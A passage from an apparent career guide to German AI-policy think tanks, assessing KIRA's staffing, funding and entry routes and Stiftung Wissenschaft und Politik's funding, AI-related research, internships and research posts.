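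Other researchers objected to the plan for data centres. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said Europe should not copy the American model, given the consequences for safety. He also thought the authors had ignored successes such as the Code of Practice. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said spending public money on partnerships with American companies would create a "false sense of security". He would instead build on Europe's strengths in chip-making machines, chip packaging and specialised models.

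Daan Juijn, a co-author, responded to the point about partnerships by saying that few European firms can build data centres at this scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American ones on its soil. I find this reply weak because an American company could presumably switch off its model remotely first, leaving Europe with a building full of chips and no frontier model to run on them. The chips would still be worth something, but carrying out the threat would hurt European users as much as the company.

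The authors write that they deliberately focused on sovereignty because a weak Europe could do little about AI risks. They take the possibility of human extinction seriously and support the Code. This answers the charge that they don't care about safety, but it doesn't show that a Europe with more computing power would use it to make AI safer.

The September strategy that Privitera edited gives more space to protecting citizens from sudden harm caused by AI. Fox and Leicht were among its seven research leads, and its senior advisers included Bengio and Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission. The strategy too focuses on access to frontier AI, mainly to foreign models, because a European one would be extremely expensive. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the strategy aims for 15 per cent by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel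 laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*).

### How people get in

KIRA does not appear to have advertised any jobs, internships or fellowships in late 2026. An organisation this small may fill posts through personal contacts, so anyone interested could check its website and write to it directly.

KIRA's known staff have different backgrounds. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University in Berlin, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*. He is KIRA's European AI Policy Lead and advises European governments, according to AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*. Neither he nor Leicht seems to have trained as an engineer, which may encourage applicants from the humanities.

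Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. He then combined a doctorate at Bayreuth on the democratic governance of AI with policy work, mostly through KIRA, as he writes in *About*. He is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large American think tank, where he studies the geopolitics of AI and the role of "AI middle powers". KIRA's register entry still listed him in June 2026, so he may have kept a role there. Carnegie's *Anton Leicht* page mentions his earlier work in parliament, government and public affairs, but not KIRA by name. It is hard to tell how much KIRA contributed to his move to Carnegie, though he was already writing about Germany's place between the great powers when he worked at KIRA.

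People who want to meet KIRA's staff can try the events of AI Safety Berlin, a network of people working on AI safety in research, policy and community building. The network and the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student group at the Hertie School, invited Fox to discuss *Europe 2031* at the school. AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right* records 206 participants. After the questions, Fox and other practitioners each hosted a small discussion table, so a student could talk to him without an introduction.

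The network also holds smaller meetings with free coworking and a lunch that participants pay for themselves. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* had 27 sign-ups and offered feedback on career plans. Newcomers are welcome. No public information shows whether anyone has found a job at KIRA this way.

### Is it a career route at all?

For most people, KIRA is probably not a practical route into AI policy. At the cost estimated above, one more full-time post would take up more than a quarter of KIRA's annual donations. If the GTR Foundation stopped giving, KIRA could hardly keep the staff it has. A newcomer would also have few colleagues to learn from, and the senior ones spend much of their time on outside projects.

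Dependence on one donor could also narrow KIRA's view. A foundation can have this effect without giving orders, simply by choosing a think tank that already shares its beliefs. If that think tank came to doubt that AI was advancing quickly, it might have to look for new money. There is no public sign that the GTR Foundation has interfered, and the register lists its gift as a donation for KIRA's general charitable purpose. interface also relies heavily on one donor, but it has a wider range of subjects to fall back on.

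I would worry more about how few people are involved. Fox worked on the safety report, *Europe 2031* and the September strategy. Ben Bucknall of Oxford and Conor McGlynn of Harvard worked on both the report and the strategy, and Bengio chaired the report and advised on the strategy. Agreement between these documents is therefore not independent confirmation. The overlap also helps anyone who does get into KIRA, because a few months of good work there can bring them to the attention of people at much larger institutions.

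Working with KIRA during a doctorate, as Leicht did, seems a realistic route because a doctoral student does not need it to provide a whole career.

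## Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik: foreign policy advice paid for by the state

SWP is far larger and more secure than KIRA, but it does much less work on advanced AI. In early 2021 it employed about 180 people, including about 60 researchers, and its federal grant has grown since.

SWP's statutes task it with researching international politics and foreign and security policy "in consultation with" the Bundestag and the federal government, and with giving them independent advice. According to SWP's *Legal Status*, it publishes the findings "where appropriate", which leaves room for confidential advice. For example, an official preparing for talks in Washington could ask an SWP researcher what the American side will want, without either of them publishing anything.

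### Money and independence

In 2023, the latest year for which it lists figures, SWP received €17.7 million from the federal budget and €4.6 million from other sources. The total was more than nine times what interface spent in 2025. The federal grant, which comes through the Chancellery, paid for all of SWP's core work.

The rest of the funding pays for special projects. It more than doubled between 2015 and 2023, while the grant rose by about 42 per cent. Some of it also comes from the state. The Defence Ministry, for instance, has funded a project on nuclear threats, according to SWP (2026). Applicants may want to check whether a post depends on this money.

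SWP accepts no research commissions, so a ministry cannot order a study from it. Researchers may seek outside money only for work that fits what they or the institute already want to do. The government still has some influence over the choice of topics. Every three years SWP draws up a research framework and discusses it with ministries and staff of the parliamentary groups. SWP's Council, which includes ministry representatives, then formally accepts it. The Chancellery also checks how SWP has spent the grant. A subject that no ministry cares about may be harder to get into the framework, but none of this lets the government dictate a result.

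### How much of the work is about AI

Very little of what SWP published in 2025 and 2026 seems to concern the risks of frontier AI. Most of its digital work is about cybersecurity and Europe's dependence on American technology.

SWP's *Research Cluster Cybersecurity and Digital Policy* connects researchers from across the institute who study digital technology as an instrument of power. Its members include specialists in migration, South Asia, space policy and the United States, so it is more of a network than a department. Between April and October 2026, the cluster published on insecure software, cyberattacks on Germany, the security of hospitals, digital relations between the EU and Turkey, and the work of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on cyber conflicts. None of these publications had AI in its title, although the AI Office gained its enforcement powers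 and Germany founded DE-AISI during those months. Although this list would not include confidential briefings, someone hired to work on frontier models would probably have few colleagues who knew the subject well.

The cluster does follow what others write about it. Mark Schrolle, of SWP's information service, compiles a free reading list for the cluster every month or two. The May issue, Schrolle (2026), *SWP-WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik*, includes a RAND study of whether frontier models help people carry out cyberattacks and two analyses of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, also from outside SWP. The March issue lists two SWP publications, one on cyber incidents in the EU and one on technology policy towards the United States. Applicants can also use the lists to see what their interviewers have been reading.

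### From global rules to European dependence

SWP took up the international regulation of AI early. In *Das globale Ringen um die Zukunft der künstlichen Intelligenz*, Dickow and Voelsen (2018) urged Germany to use its influence in international forums to regulate AI in politically sensitive areas. They also wanted the government to examine where AI could help it plan foreign policy, and with what data.

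Seven years later, in *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II*, Daniel Voelsen (2025) had little hope of global rules on AI. He describes a pact between the US president and the heads of the large technology companies. The executives refrain from criticising him, and he offers them light regulation at home and support against regulators abroad. A government with these interests will reject binding international rules, and no other state is strong enough to make it accept them. Voelsen points to the AI summit in France in February 2025, where the American delegation refused to sign even a non-binding declaration. He concludes that Germany should plan for a world without effective global regulation, which makes European and national rules more important.

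Voelsen thinks those rules are also under threat. He fears that Washington will tell the EU to repeal much of its digital law or stop applying it to American companies. Europe would find it hard to refuse, because it depends on those companies. If Microsoft stopped supplying security updates, for example, much of Europe's public administration would be at risk. JD Vance had already asked during the election campaign why the United States should defend NATO allies that regulate companies like X. Voelsen would like Europe to respond together, but he advises the German government to prepare for these conflicts at home as well.

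The pact now looks weaker than it did in April 2025, at least for AI companies. By February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over limits on military AI. Voelsen's advice still applies, because Europe would depend just as much on American companies that had quarrelled with their president. The paper is less useful to someone who wants to work on the AI Act. Voelsen's summary of the EU's digital rules covers data protection, competition, the security of infrastructure and online debate, but not the AI Act.

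He also writes that Trump is reshaping the American system of government along authoritarian lines, which a German minister would be unlikely to say in public. SWP's researchers can evidently ignore diplomatic caution. This is weaker evidence that they are independent of the German government, because the criticism is of the American one.

In *Europe's cybersecurity depends on the United States*, Alexandra Paulus (2025) breaks this dependence into parts for cybersecurity. American companies dominate the markets for security software and for information about cyber threats. The US military also gathers some of this information, and Washington helps to fund open-source software and the databases that record known software flaws. In the German edition, which SWP published in November 2025, Paulus warns that without the leading American companies, Europe's IT specialists would lose access to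 information on especially advanced threats. This breakdown is useful because the parts probably differ a great deal in how much they would cost to replace. Europe could take over the funding of a database fairly quickly, while building rivals to the American security companies would take years.

In January 2026 Paulus and Voelsen asked what Germany and the EU should do if the United States used this dependence against them. Their chapter is in *Mit, ohne, gegen Washington* (Lippert and Mair 2026), a volume on Europe's relations with the United States. About five months later, the US ordered foreign users of Anthropic's Fable model to be cut off, so the question now applied to frontier AI. SWP has people who could analyse that case, but none of the cluster's titles from the following months addresses it.

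The only English-language SWP paper with AI in its title between late January and mid-April 2026 came from migration research. In *Algorithmic Migration*, published in March, Amrei Meier describes how governments and private companies use AI to screen applicants, manage borders and integrate new arrivals. Migrants also use digital tools, for instance to find work. Meier asks how Germany and the EU can make procedures more efficient without weakening data protection, equal treatment and human rights. The AI Act classes many migration and border control systems as high-risk, so her work is relevant to a different part of the law from the one that sets duties for companies like OpenAI.

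### Internships, student jobs and visits

SWP's internships in Berlin last three months, are full-time and pay €450 a month. Applicants must have a bachelor's degree and be enrolled in a further degree, usually a master's, for the whole internship. The application deadline for internships starting on 1 April 2026 was 31 December 2025. SWP asked for very good English, but its general requirements did not mention German.

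For anyone interested in AI, the International Security division was a better option for an internship than the Global Issues division. Global Issues was taking interns for subjects such as climate, migration and the United Nations, but not technology. International Security listed cybersecurity, "especially emerging tech", among its topics and welcomed students of engineering and the natural sciences. They had to show that they had already studied one of the division's topics, but a minor subject was enough.

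The low pay is a serious obstacle. An intern earns €1,350 over the whole three months, barely more than a student assistant at interface earns in one month of half-time work. Interns may work at most nine hours a week in another job, so most will need savings, a grant or help from their parents.

SWP also employs student assistants. In April 2025 it advertised a one-year, part-time post in event management, with the option of an extension. The job offered a view of how policy advice works, but no research on AI. SWP's *Bewerbungsbogen für ein Praktikum in der Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik* provides for internships at the Brussels office only if a degree programme requires them.

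The Brussels office takes visiting scholars for three to six months. They get a desk and access to SWP's resources, but no money. According to SWP's *Internships / Visiting Scholars*, they must have their own funding, a developed research project, and a place on a doctoral programme or a post at a university, think tank or similar institute. They must also show why the project matters for SWP's research. They can apply at any time. For a doctoral student with a scholarship and a thesis on AI, this is probably the easiest way to work at SWP without waiting for a vacancy.

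Doctoral students have one other possible route, the Berlin Graduate School for Global and Transregional Studies, with which SWP supports early-career researchers. The school is part of a research cluster on challenges to liberal ideas of political order, so a thesis on AI and democracy might fit, but one on testing models for dangerous abilities probably would not. SWP itself offers no scholarships or research grants.

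### Research posts and who holds them

SWP announces vacancies on its German-language pages and asks people not to send unsolicited applications. Its English pages give no terms for research posts, but its state funding determines some of them. SWP has to apply the TVöD, so a researcher with a master's degree would probably start in grade E13, above interface's salary range for a policy researcher. The federal grant is steady enough to pay for permanent posts, but a new researcher may not get one.

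German is probably close to essential. Members of the Bundestag and ministry officials are the main readers, and several of the larger studies came out in German first. Lippert and Mair's volume appeared in English two months after the original. *Mehr Macht, weniger Markt* (Hilpert and Lohmann 2025), a study of how states use economic power that includes a chapter by Voelsen on technology, took about six months to appear in English.

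Paulus is the clearest example of a move from interface to SWP. She was deputy head of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's office in Brazil from 2015 to 2017 and had also worked in the Bundestag. She then wrote a doctorate at Chemnitz on how countries such as Brazil and Turkey shape the rules for state behaviour in cyberspace. According to her about:intel profile, she was a non-resident fellow at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now interface) during the doctorate. The think tank made her a project director for cybersecurity policy in 2021. She joined SWP in 2024 and now co-heads its digital cluster, according to SWP's *Dr. Alexandra Paulus*.

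The fellowship may well have helped her get the job at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, and three years of running projects there must have made her more attractive to SWP. But she specialised in cybersecurity throughout, so her career does not show that SWP would hire someone from interface's AI programme. She also already had a doctorate and several years of work experience when she arrived.

Voelsen's career suggests that people can stay at SWP for a long time. He wrote about AI there in 2018 and was still publishing with the institute in April 2026, by then mostly on technology and power politics. Meier seems to have come to AI from another field. A month before her paper on algorithms, SWP published a paper she co-wrote on psychological support for displaced people. Researchers at SWP can apparently move into AI from a field they already know, which may be more realistic than waiting for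 a post with AI in its title.

### Is SWP a good place to work on AI?

SWP's great advantage is its access to the federal government. It exists to advise officials and discusses its research plans with them, while interface and KIRA have to persuade officials to listen. But that access is most useful on foreign and security policy. Somebody who wants to influence how the AI Office applies the Code of Practice would gain less from knowing people in the Foreign Office or the Defence Ministry.

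It would be risky to build a career plan around a frontier AI post at SWP, because the institute may not create one. It plans its research three years at a time, and its publications up to October 2026 show little sign of a move towards frontier AI. One could still argue that SWP will have to hire for the subject because it is becoming a security question, and the National Security Council's decision to found DE-AISI supports this. If the Chancellery starts asking what a model like Mythos means for German security, SWP would be an obvious place to turn, and a researcher who already understood such models would be valuable there.

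Candidates whose AI topic is already a foreign policy topic probably have the best chance. Someone with a doctorate on American export controls for AI chips, or on military AI in a conflict between the United States and China, would fit SWP's mandate. A specialist in model testing or the AI Act would find it much harder to show that they fit, even if they knew more about AI.
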